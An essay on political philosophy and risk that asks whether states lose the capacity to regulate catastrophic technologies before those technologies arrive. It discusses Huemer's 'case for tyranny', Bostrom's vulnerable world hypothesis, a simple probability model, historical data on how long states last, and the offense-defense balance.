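# Whether States Lose the Capacity to Regulate Dangerous Technology Before the Worst of It Arrives

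## The argument for the state from dangerous technology, and the doubt about timing

Political philosophers have long disagreed about what, if anything, justifies the state. The usual justifications are consent, public order and the protection of rights. A more recent one is that some future invention may let one person or a small group kill millions of people, and only a state could find and stop everyone who would try. Writers have applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence. Even a philosopher who otherwise thinks people could do without a state has found it troubling.

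The argument assumes that the state will still be able and willing to act when the invention arrives. But states weaken, narrow groups take them over, and technologies spread to places where no regulator can reach them. If those things tend to happen first, the argument is for an institution that will be missing, or present only in name, when people need it.

### States and what they can do

The standard definition of the state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. His 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* defines a state by its means rather than its aims, as a human community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. For dangerous technology, it matters that this monopoly ends at the border, since a pathogen from a foreign laboratory can cross it. It also matters that the definition doesn't require competence, since a government can hold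 off every rival army and militia without knowing what happens in its own universities' laboratories.

State capacity is a state's ability to do what it decides to do. To stop people from ordering the DNA of a lethal virus, for example, a government has to know who sells synthetic DNA, who buys it, and which sequences are dangerous. It has to reach a decision and raise the money to carry it out. Its inspectors and courts have to enforce the rule against firms that would rather ignore it. It also needs most firms and scientists to obey without being inspected, because no state has enough inspectors to check them all. A state that is hopeless at one of these four things may fail to control the technology even if it is good at the other three.

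Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, uses a broader notion in *The Secular Decline of the American State* (2025). He measures the American state by four abilities: to decide by reason and law, to deliver benefits to citizens, to prevent harm by private actors, and to reform its own institutions as conditions change. The argument from technology depends most directly on the ability to prevent private harm, but the others also matter. A state that delivers little will have few supporters, as Sitaraman observes, and a regulator with few supporters cannot count on much obedience. A state that cannot reform itself will have to regulate each new technology through agencies built for older ones.

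A state may also have the capacity to regulate a technology but be unwilling to use it. For example, a government may be able to close a laboratory but decline to because the laboratory's owners pay for its election campaigns. Political scientists call it capture when a narrow group, sometimes the regulated firms themselves, uses a state's powers for its own benefit.

The other side of the problem is destructive capability, meaning a technology that lets its user cause mass death or social collapse, taken together with the cost and skill needed to use it. The cost matters as much as the effect. Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, counts nine states with nuclear weapons and knows of no group outside a government that has ever had one. This is because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the physical properties of these materials,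 rather than anyone's design, make them very hard to produce. The energy itself would cost little. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, while the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars.

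Nielsen calls the opposite case "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, easily executed, immensely destructive procedures that are close to ungovernable. He points out that whether such a recipe exists depends on more than physics. Whether a given microbe can start a pandemic, for example, depends on what people's immune systems can already fight. A destructive capability can therefore shrink without any ban if the people it threatens become harder to hurt.

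### Huemer's case for tyranny

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, defended anarchism in his book *The Problem of Political Authority*. In July 2020 he published a blog post, *The Case for Tyranny*, on the strongest objection to libertarianism (Huemer 2020). He wrote that until recently he had not thought any objection very strong, but that this one is "hard to answer". The title is partly a joke, since by "tyranny" he means a state that intrudes a good deal on private life, and he has no interest in censorship or prison camps.

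He starts with the stakes. If the species lasts another million years, with an average population of eight billion and lives of eighty years, there will be 100 trillion future lives. A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of ending the species this century then has an expected cost of 100 million lives. Huemer grants that the inputs are guesses. (The rest of the argument can do without them, since somebody who cares only about people now alive also has a strong interest in not dying.)

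He then argues that free societies have done better than unfree ones in almost every respect but have more crime. The extra crime was worth accepting because one criminal could kill at most hundreds of people in an extreme case, and thousands in a single instance. Until now, only governments could kill more people than that.

Huemer expects technology to change this, because advances tend to share three features. They are more potent, which lets a user produce larger effects. They are more efficient, so those effects take less money, time, effort and expertise. They are also "pervertable", meaning that their power to do good can be used to do harm. A jet airliner, for example, carries enough chemical energy to move hundreds of people quickly and cheaply, and on September 11, 2001 hijackers used that energy against buildings. Huemer argues that if these three features develop far enough, one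 person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. He does not claim to know how, but as an illustration he imagines a cheap genetic engineering device that a non-expert could use to design either a kitten or a virus that spreads like Covid-19 and kills like AIDS.

The last step of Huemer's argument assumes only that humans are diverse, not that they are wicked or suicidal. Among eight billion people, he argues, there will be someone who thinks that destroying everything is a good idea, and that person has so far lacked only the means. Huemer writes that once any individual has the means, the species will be gone the next day, though he extended this to a year in a reply to a reader.

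He considers four responses:

- (a) *Targeted restrictions.* The state controls only the really dangerous technologies. This has worked so far because there are few of them, and it may fail when there are many, or when nobody foresees which ones are dangerous.
- (b) *Defensive technologies.* People build protection against each main threat. Again they may not foresee the threat, and Huemer thinks that destroying is generally cheaper than protecting.
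- (c) *Tyranny, or the end of privacy.* Everyone lives under constant monitoring, government officials above all, so that others can step in when somebody begins an attack.
- (d) *A better alternative.* Huemer left this one blank and asked his readers to fill it in.

The projection is the weakest part of the argument. Even if each advance makes destruction cheaper, total destruction may never become cheap enough for one person, because its cost could keep falling forever and still level off above what an individual can afford. Nuclear weapons are eighty years old and no private person has one. But a weaker projection would still support the argument. A technology with which one person could kill ten million people would fall far short of ending the species, but it would still be a strong reason for some authority to keep it out of most hands.

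A reader pointed out that Huemer's post contradicts his book. In the book, he argues that defence costs less than attack and gives this as one reason armies would gradually disappear under anarchism, but in the post he claims the reverse. Both claims could be true of different weapons, since an invading army is much easier to defend against than a virus. But Huemer would then need to argue against defensive technology separately for each threat, and his only example is Cold War missile defence.

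More important for the defence of the state, Huemer himself concludes little from all this. He remarks in the comments that a government already exists and will probably not go away soon, so the question is which policies it should follow, not whether there should be one. An argument for keeping states at all needs the further premise that nothing else could do the job. Several of his readers rejected that premise, proposing strict liability for manufacturers or monitoring by private companies. Huemer returned to the problem in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Huemer* (2021), a long interview about anarchy and progress that includes about ten minutes on the case for tyranny.

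### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A year before Huemer's post, Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a more cautious and precise treatment of the same fear. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

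Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make civilisation's devastation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". A world in that condition has three features. First, states have limited means of preventive policing. They cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, global governance is limited, with no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives are diverse. Many actors pursue their own interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

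Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, he notes, this is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to identify when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. Even people who detest surveillance might accept a lot of it to prevent the occasional loss of a whole region.

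His scheme has four kinds of vulnerability. He calls the kind that worries Huemer Type-1, or "easy nukes": a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably bring about devastation. He imagines a world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to make the world vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. It would count as vulnerable if the same five people could use that year to make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release.

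In a Type-2a vulnerability, "safe first strike", powerful actors, mostly states, can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which neither side could hide its submarines, so whoever struck first would survive. In Type-2b, "worse global warming", a great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, as drivers and farmers would if the same emissions caused 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of three. Type-0, "surprising strangelets", is an accident that nobody had reason to expect, such as a physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Bostrom thinks the chance of that outcome is negligible, but he cites the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the calculated six because its designers had misjudged one isotope of lithium.

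A defence of the state that rests on stopping individuals therefore applies to only one of the four types. A state's effective control of its own citizens gives little protection against a first strike, and Bostrom thinks it could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting.

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Halting technology altogether is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though it can make sense to forgo particular lines of research. Changing people's motives helps less than one would expect, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands. Halving the apocalyptic residual might therefore cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. The other two are extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance,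 and he holds that a general ability to withstand black balls requires both.

He concludes, more narrowly than many summaries suggest, that these considerations give a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason in favour that others may outweigh. He does not weigh those other reasons, which include the danger of despotism. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he finds it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he makes the strength of the reason roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Nielsen supplies a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to turn up, even if policing and governance stay as limited as they are. Nielsen sees a continuum of positions between the two. The nearer the world lies to the friendly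 end, the weaker the argument for the state from dangerous technology.

### How much capacity would be enough

Some arithmetic shows what "extremely effective" policing would have to mean. Suppose that a million people have access to a means of mass destruction, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to use it in a given year. On average, there is one attempt a year. If the state stops 99 per cent of attempts, on average one succeeds each century.

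| Share of attempts stopped | Average time between successes | Chance of at least one success in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 years | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 100 years | about 63% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 years | about 10% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 years | about 1% |

No police force stops ordinary crime at anything near the rates in the table's lower rows. Bostrom points out that even highly functional states, which try hard to prevent murder, do not prevent all of it. The table also shows how much a modest decline matters. A state that slips from stopping 99 per cent of attempts to stopping 98 per cent has doubled the danger, though hardly anyone would notice the change in everyday policing.

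The state can also reduce the number of people with access. If licensing and control of materials cut the million to ten thousand, there would be one attempt a century even without any policing. If the police then stopped 99 per cent of attempts, there would be one disaster in ten thousand years. The way these two reductions multiply is much of the reason for practical interest in chokepoints, which are scarce inputs, such as enriched uranium, through which a state can control a technology.

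A million is an invented figure, but not an absurd one. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, John Sotos (2017) used the same two quantities to model how long civilisations survive. To get a real number for the model, he searched PubMed, the database of biomedical research, and found about 180,000 people who had each written five or more papers indexed under "genetic techniques" between 2008 and 2015. He calls this a maximum, because some authors publish under more than one name. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt each year, there would be an attempt every five or six years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) considers the objection that an attacker would need considerable capital for staff and equipment as well as knowledge, and uses 2,755 entities instead of 180,000 scientists. At the same odds, that means one attempt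 in about 360 years. Even before considering motive, these two estimates of access differ by a factor of 65.

The one-in-a-million chance is not based on any measurement, and an average can mislead because it treats everyone with access as equally likely to attack and as acting independently. Sotos raises the case of somebody who learns the technique in order to end civilisation, for whom the yearly chance is close to one. A handful of such people would add far more risk than all the harmless scientists combined. The 99 per cent is just as artificial, because attackers learn from their predecessors' failures. The example can show how reliable a state would need to be under stated assumptions, but not how likely a disaster is.

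### Two claims about time

The argument for the state from dangerous technology can now be stated in a way that shows it depends on timing. The doubt about this argument, the timing claim, is as follows.

1. A state can restrain a destructive capability only if it has both the capacity and the will to do so when that capability arrives.
2. States lose capacity or will in several ways: they decay, narrow groups capture them, or the technology spreads to people and places beyond their reach.
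3. Regaining what a state has lost takes longer than losing it, and may take longer than the interval between the first clear warning and the first use.
4. The most destructive capabilities lie further in the future than the next serious loss of this kind.
5. Therefore states are likely to lose the capacity to restrain the most destructive capabilities before those capabilities arrive.

The preservation claim is a defence of the state that tries to make do without any forecast about particular technologies.

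6. Nobody knows which destructive capabilities will come, or when.
7. Against some of them, a state would protect people better than any arrangement without a state.
8. People who keep a state can still dissolve it later, whereas people who have dissolved one cannot quickly get it back.
9. Keeping states does not create more danger than it removes.
10. Therefore keeping states in being is the safer default for as long as that ignorance lasts.

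The two claims are in tension, since a state that has lost its capacity protects nobody and premise 7 would fail. But both draw support from Sitaraman's argument that building a state is harder than breaking one, because a government can dismiss its experts in a week but cannot hire people with decades of experience that quickly. This is a reason both to fear that lost capacity will stay lost and to preserve the capacity that remains.

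How much the timing claim weakens the argument for the state depends on what "lose the capacity" means. On a strong reading, the world passes a point, perhaps without anyone noticing, after which no feasible effort will keep the technology out of dangerous hands. If that is right, the argument gives no reason to keep states to protect against the worst inventions, though it might still give a reason to keep them to protect against lesser inventions that come earlier.

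On a weak version of the doubt, restraint only becomes harder. A rule that a state could once have enforced with a few licences and inspections comes to require house searches, permanent surveillance, or a war. There is a governance window, a period in which a state can restrain the technology by tolerable means, and it closes gradually. The argument for the state still holds, but it becomes an argument for acting early. It can fail in practice if the remaining measures are ones that a free society refuses to take.

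The rival view is that the state's capacity grows along with the danger, because the same progress that arms individuals also equips governments. Bostrom gives this some support. He sees a fast and fairly robust trend towards states that can monitor their citizens, much stronger than any trend towards global governance, and calculates that if continuous surveillance cost about $140 a person each year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He is less sure about the digital realm, where encryption makes surveillance harder. Sitaraman dates a long decline in the abilities of the American state from around the moon landings of 1969 to 1972. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can get better at watching people while it loses the scientists who could tell it what to look for and the courts and agencies that could act on what it sees.

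The rival view also has a timing problem. States that build capacity in response to a danger will have it only after the danger has become visible, and Bostrom doubts that this will be soon enough. The kind of surveillance system he describes would take many years to build, but states could have only days of warning if a laboratory publishes a result and somebody else works out how to misuse it.

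## Why the order of events matters

The timing claim compares the time until the next serious loss of state capacity with the time until the most destructive capabilities arrive. Nobody knows either, but a simple model can show how the conclusion depends on both, and on how quickly a state can rebuild lost capacity.

### A model with three rates

Suppose a state either has or lacks the capacity to restrain a certain capability. A state with this capacity loses it at a yearly rate s, and a state without it rebuilds it at rate r. The capability arrives at rate c. All three rates are constant, and the three processes are independent. A rate of 0.5 per cent a year means an average wait of 200 years, and 1 per cent means 100 years.

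When either of two such events could happen, the chance that a particular one comes first is its own rate divided by the sum of both rates. If s is 0.5 per cent and c is 1 per cent, arrivals are twice as frequent as failures, so a failure comes first one time in three. The rest is bookkeeping:

1. The state starts with capacity. It fails before the capability arrives with chance s/(s + c).
2. Once it has failed, the capability arrives before the state rebuilds with chance c/(r + c), and capacity is then absent on arrival. The state rebuilds first with chance r/(r + c), which leads back to step 1.
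3. Call the chance that capacity is absent on arrival P. After a return to step 1 the chance is P again, because constant rates have no memory. So P = s/(s + c) × [c/(r + c) + P × r/(r + c)].
4. Multiplying both sides by (s + c)(r + c) gives P(s + c)(r + c) = sc + srP. Expanding the left side produces another srP, which cancels the one on the right. Dividing by c then leaves P(s + r + c) = s, so P = s/(s + r + c).

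With s at 0.5 per cent, c at 1 per cent and no rebuilding, the chance is one third. If states rebuild at 2 per cent a year, taking fifty years on average, the chance falls to one seventh. If earlier technologies double s to 1 per cent and states do not rebuild, it rises to one half. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured any of the three rates. The table keeps s at 0.5 per cent and varies the other two.

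| Average time to rebuild | Capability expected in 10 years | In 100 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 33% | 71% |
| 200 years | 5% | 25% | 42% |
| 50 years | 4% | 14% | 19% |
| 10 years | 2% | 4% | 5% |

Rebuilding the state hardly matters if the dangerous capability is close, because the state will probably not have failed before it arrives, but almost everything depends on rebuilding if the capability is remote.

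The formula gives a chance above one half only when s is greater than r + c. If states recover at least as fast as they fail, the chance stays below one half however long the capability takes to arrive. So premise 4, that the worst capabilities are further off than the next serious loss, doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. If a capability is 500 years away, the model gives a 71 per cent chance of at least one loss before it arrives, but a state that recovers in fifty years will usually have recovered by then.

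A state can take longer to rebuild than to break and still have capacity most of the time. The share of time it spends without capacity depends on how long rebuilding takes compared with the interval between losses. If a government dismisses its experts in a week, takes 30 years to replace them, and then works well for 200 years before repeating the mistake, it lacks capacity for 30 years in every 230, or 13 per cent of the time.

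Still, a one-in-seven chance of facing an engineered plague without a competent government would be worth worrying about. The formula also assumes that the state works today. If the state has already lost its capacity, the same steps give a probability of (s + c)/(s + r + c), which with the fifty-year rebuilding time is three sevenths instead of one seventh.

### What the model leaves out

The least realistic assumption is that the processes don't affect each other. The technical progress that brings the worst capability closer may first produce milder ones that weaken the state. Bostrom gives a reason to expect the milder ones first. He makes his urn of inventions "highly tubular" because some technologies have to exist before others can, so no society will have jet planes while still using flint axes. A weapon that kills a billion people will probably have predecessors that kill thousands.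 If those predecessors weaken governments, s rises just before the worst capability arrives, and a model with constant rates understates the danger.

Alarm could instead make a state more able to regulate. In Bostrom's story of the easily made nuclear bomb, a government that tries to ban nuclear physics beforehand faces enormous legal and political challenges, partly because it can't explain the ban without giving the secret away. In his optimistic version, after bombs have destroyed a few cities, the government can probably find the political will to confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants and raid homes. In the pessimistic version, law and order break down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. He doesn't estimate which is more likely. It would presumably depend on whether the first attacks were bad enough to frighten people into accepting controls but small enough for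 a government to survive.

The model also treats the technology's arrival as a single moment, but Bostrom thinks that some technologies might need specialised equipment for several years before an average person could use them. During that time, laboratories could screen the few people with access, which would give a weak state some time to recover. But the state would then have to keep its capacity for as long as the danger lasts. Bostrom says this is until protection becomes affordable or the technology is lost, and possibly for ever. At a failure rate of 0.5 per cent a year, a state that is working when the technology arrives has a 22 per cent chance of failing within the next fifty years.

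The risk is greater when several countries can develop the technology. Suppose that ten countries have laboratories able to produce a dangerous capability, that their states fail and recover independently, and that each has a one-in-seven chance of lacking the capacity to regulate it when it arrives. The chance that at least one of them lacks that capacity is then about 79 per cent. For a weapon that crosses borders, this figure may be more relevant than the one for a single country, and it makes the claim that states lose capacity before the worst technology arrives look much stronger.

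### How long states last

The nearest thing to a measurement of s comes from research on how long states have lasted. *The vulnerability of aging states*, by Marten Scheffer, Egbert van Nes, Luke Kemp and colleagues (2023), examines whether states become frailer with age, as people do. It uses 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800 in the MOROS database and 291 polities in the Seshat database, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

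They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to work out how the risk of death changes with age. They found that a state's risk of ending rose over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off, so that a few states lasted for millennia. Scheffer explains in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that the form of government made very little difference.

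Scheffer suspects that states lose resilience as they age, so each shock takes longer to recover from. For example, the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovered more slowly each time. If that pattern were general, r would fall with age while s rose, which is about the worst combination for the argument for the state. But the team has only a few such cases, and Scheffer concedes that the necessary data don't exist for most premodern states.

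*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011), by contrast, found that the rate at which empires collapse does not depend on their age. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found the same with 168 empires instead of Arbesman's 41. Empires lasted 298 years on average in Ciliberti's data and about 220 in Arbesman's. These lifespans correspond to constant collapse rates of about 0.34 and 0.45 per cent a year, so the illustrative 0.5 per cent is not absurd. With c at 1 per cent and no rebuilding, the two rates give a chance of between a quarter and a third that capacity is absent when the worst technology arrives.

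The disagreement may come from missing data. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, notes that a state which collapsed within a few years may have left too little for archaeologists to find, and that historians may classify it as a revolt. Seshat mostly samples at intervals of a century, so a state as short-lived as the republican Commonwealth of England, which lasted eleven years, can fall between two samples. Wand built a model in which the risk of collapse never changes but young states are less likely to enter the record. It fitted the MOROS data almost exactly as well as the ageing model did, and the Seshat data slightly less well. The apparent safety of young states could therefore be an artefact of missing records, though Wand doesn't claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues.

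The choice of cases also matters. Ciliberti's database counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) leaves out thirty polities because their dates or statehood were too doubtful. Two of these, Elam and Venice, are among the five longest-lived in Ciliberti's list.

Ciliberti also measured each empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered. He found that empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended, while longer-lived ones shrank over roughly the last fifth of their lives. Territory is a crude measure of capacity, but this is a reason not to count on a long, visible decline during which people could start rebuilding.

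Scheffer and colleagues stopped at 1800 partly because many later states still exist and partly because they think modern states behave differently. Scheffer suggests that modern technology and international economic cooperation may make today's states more stable, but in the University of Exeter's announcement of the study he warns against assuming they are immune to what destabilised earlier ones. Trade and finance can also spread a crisis between countries. These are guesses about whether states have become more or less stable, and nobody has a comparable failure rate for modern ones.

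### The end of a regime, of a state and of order

Even a perfect record of when states ended would not show when they lost capacity. A regime ends when the rules about who governs change. A state ends when its organisation dissolves or another state absorbs it. Order ends when nobody can enforce rules in the territory. Kemp acknowledges that the end dates in MOROS mix these together. Some mark the collapse of political, economic and social institutions, and others only a new dynasty installed by a coup. Others mark a change of political form, such as Rome's move from republic to empire, after which Rome under Augustus could still collect taxes and command legions.

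*Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) models how political regimes move between autocracy and democracy, and calculates mean lifetimes of about 84 years for full autocracies and 337 for full democracies. The figure for democracies is an extrapolation, because no modern democracy is that old. Neither figure measures a state's capacity to regulate, since a new government can keep the old one's inspectors and laboratories.

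A state can also lose capacity while it officially continues to exist. International lawyers presume that a state survives even very long lapses in government. *Three Reconstructions of 'Effectiveness'* cites the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Syria as states whose continuity only this presumption can explain. A researcher who counted only states that ceased to exist would record no failure in either country, even though for long periods neither government could have inspected a laboratory in much of its territory.

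The historical rates therefore err in both directions as estimates of s. They include coups and conquests that left a working administration in place, and they omit states that stopped working without ending. The record is even less useful for estimating r, on which the model's result mostly depends, because lists of start and end dates don't show how long a comparable capacity took to return.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

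A fully capable state may still regulate too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the standard account of why. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) argues that a technology is easy to control early in its development, when nobody can predict its social effects, but that by the time those effects are visible it is often too deeply embedded to control easily. Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control".

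Collingridge wanted societies to escape the dilemma by making their mistakes easier to correct, rather than by predicting better. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that later writers took up this idea but neglected several of his others, such as keeping a range of technical options open so that a society never depends on one. For example, many small units leave more choices open than a few very large, specialised installations.

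That advice fits power stations better than weapons, because many small units are easier to abandon one by one but harder to monitor. Bostrom proposes the opposite arrangement for DNA synthesis, in which a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order and nobody else can buy the machines. This would make misuse easier to prevent, but society would depend heavily on those few providers and the officials who monitor them.

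States can also fail to regulate a technology when they know it is dangerous. Collingridge had unforeseen side effects in mind, but the danger of a weapon can be obvious from the start. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before the first bomb, and soon tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on it. When he and Einstein alerted the American government, it could have used the early warning to try to restrict the technology, but it wanted the bomb and set out to build it.

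Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" to describe how technology changes exponentially while legal and social institutions change in small steps. Adam Thierer, in an essay for Technology Liberation Front (2018), considers Collingridge's dilemma essentially the same problem. But Collingridge's dilemma can arise even when a technology changes slowly, if its harms stay hidden until people depend on it. Legislators face the pacing problem when technology changes faster than they can agree on a rule, even if everybody knows the harms.

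The pacing problem also shows that capacity is relative to what a state has to control. A health ministry that could supervise twenty dangerous-pathogen laboratories may be unable to supervise two thousand with the same staff and powers. It would have lost the relevant capacity without any decay. In the model this is a rise in s, which could not be detected by studying collapsed empires.

### Whether the order of inventions can be predicted

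A state that knew roughly which inventions were coming, and in what order, could prepare for the dangerous ones or delay them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn makes invention look far too random. Even a device that seems to come from one engineer's imagination builds on neighbouring technologies through explainable steps. Researchers could therefore map possible technologies in what he calls a "tech tree", after the charts in strategy games, and mark the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He compares this with a car mechanic, who can't describe every part of a car but knows what each group of parts does and which groups tend to fail.

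Bostrom had already conceded part of this. He defends a principle of differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but admits that it makes little sense if every ball comes as a complete surprise. To accommodate the principle, he suggests imagining that a ball's texture gives some clue to its colour, and that elastic bands connect some balls, so that pulling one out drags others with it. He argues that even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, it is better for the protection to come before the weapon. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers because slightly cheaper nuclear power could not make up for an easier route to a bomb.

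The order of inventions is easier to predict than their dates. It is fairly safe to say that nobody will assemble a virus at home before there are cheap machines for making DNA. A government can use this to decide which machines to track, but not to work out whether it has five years or fifty. Ćirković admits that critics may think a map of the whole sequence is too complex to draw. In reply he lists confident predictions that turned out wrong, including Orville Wright's that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris. But Wright was one of the people who understood the technology best, so his mistake does little to support the case for forecasting. A good map would also be dangerous to publish, since it would show an attacker where to look.

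Bostrom's argument for postponing the riskiest technologies depends partly on civilisation getting better at handling them. In the three-rate model, where states don't improve, postponing a dangerous technology from 100 years away to 500 raises the chance that states lack the capacity to regulate it when it arrives. That chance rises from 14 to 19 per cent if states rebuild lost capacity in fifty years, and from 33 to 71 per cent if they never rebuild it. The delay might still be worth having, since it means four more centuries without the danger, but it helps states prepare only if somebody uses the time to build capacity faster than it decays.

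## How a state becomes too weak to regulate

The three-rate model simply assumes that states lose capacity at some yearly rate. Whether technology is likely to raise that rate depends on how states lose capacity, and writers describe two ways. In one, cheap weapons leave a government unable to protect its citizens, who then withdraw the money and obedience it depends on. In the other, companies and individuals adopt a new technology so much faster than government agencies do that, without any attack on the government, the agencies lose track of what they are supposed to regulate.

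### The loss-of-protection spiral

Émile Torres, who writes about global catastrophic risks, gave a stark version of the first account in the Nautilus essay *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (2019). Torres starts from Thomas Hobbes's idea that people give up some freedoms to a state in exchange for security, and argues that states can't provide that security if anyone anywhere can attack anyone anywhere else. Torres thinks states are already beginning to fail, and that the trend is towards Hobbes's war of all against all.

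The essay moves quickly from failed protection to anarchy. With the missing steps filled in, the argument describes a loop:

1. Cheap means of attack spread, and the police stop a smaller share of attacks.
2. Citizens see that the state can't protect them and pay for guards, gates or armed groups instead.
3. Having paid for protection once, they resist paying again through taxes. They also report less to the police and obey fewer rules.
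4. With less money, information and obedience, the police stop a still smaller share of attacks, which sends more citizens to private protection.

Such a loop need not end in collapse, because every link has to be strong for it to destroy a state. Weaker policing leads to private protection, private protection leads to lost support, and lost support weakens policing further. Suppose, using invented figures, that the police lose 10 per cent of their capacity and each of these three links passes on 80 per cent of the change. The first loss then causes a second of about 5 per cent and a third of about 2.6 per cent, and the losses eventually total about 20 per cent. If each link passes on only half, the total is about 11 per cent. If each passes on everything, the losses never stop. If frightened citizens respond by giving the police more money, one link works in reverse and the state recovers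 part of what it lost.

Torres uses the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word "omniviolence" for a world in which the ratio of killers to killed has become extremely small. Torres illustrates it with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which three people load ten million tiny drones into trucks, each with a gram or two of explosive, and program them to find human targets in New York. If one in ten succeeds, the three attackers kill a million people, or about 333,000 each. The nineteen hijackers of September 11, 2001 killed about 160 people each, so the drones would make an attacker roughly 2,000 times as lethal. But even at ten dollars apiece, ten million drones would cost $100 million, and an order that size would be hard to hide.

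Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum, two writers on security law, describe the problem differently in *The Future of Violence* (2015). In one of their scenarios, retold by Nautilus, a man in Nigeria tricks women and teenage girls into installing software that records them, then blackmails them. The scenario is based on a real case, but the real culprit lived in California, where the FBI caught him and he was sentenced to six years in prison. He might have escaped in many other countries, whose governments have "neither the will nor the means" to pursue such cases. In the scenario, Americans are exposed even though their own state has lost none of its capacity, because the attacker can choose to work from a country with a weaker state.

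These writers also disagree about what to do. Wittes and Blum want stronger states, better cooperation between them, and more duties for the companies that run the networks. Deudney favours arms control, partly to keep governments limited, since a state that lets nobody have a weapon has less reason to watch everybody. Torres thinks states can't rescue themselves. *Superintelligence and the future of governance* (Torres, 2019) considers the proposal that states become a little less liberal and monitor their citizens on a large scale, but objects that the spread of offensive power also undermines states' capacity to enforce the law. Torres argues that the only plausible escape is a world authority run by a friendly superintelligence. The Nautilus essay admits that such a proposal is fantastical.

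Torres's objection to surveillance holds only if states wait to adopt it until their police are losing control. The spread of dangerous weapons doesn't disable a government's cameras and wiretaps, so a state that set them up beforehand might still be able to make arrests. Torres also concedes that offensive technologies may lag behind defensive ones, in which case the spiral would never start.

### Whether attack gains on defence

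Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In one of their models, an attacker searches software for flaws to exploit, while a defender searches for flaws to repair. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds some of them at random. The expected number of flaws the attacker can use is the number the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender misses. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 10 × 0.9 = 9 usable flaws.

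| Flaws found by each side | Usable flaws left to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find it in ground invasions too. In one example, a border has ten points where an army could break through, and an attacker needs a two-to-one advantage at a point to do so. Small armies favour the attacker, who can mass troops at one point while the defender has to spread them over ten. Once both armies are large enough, the defender can hold every point. France didn't extend the Maginot Line along its whole border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both sides had had twice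 the resources.

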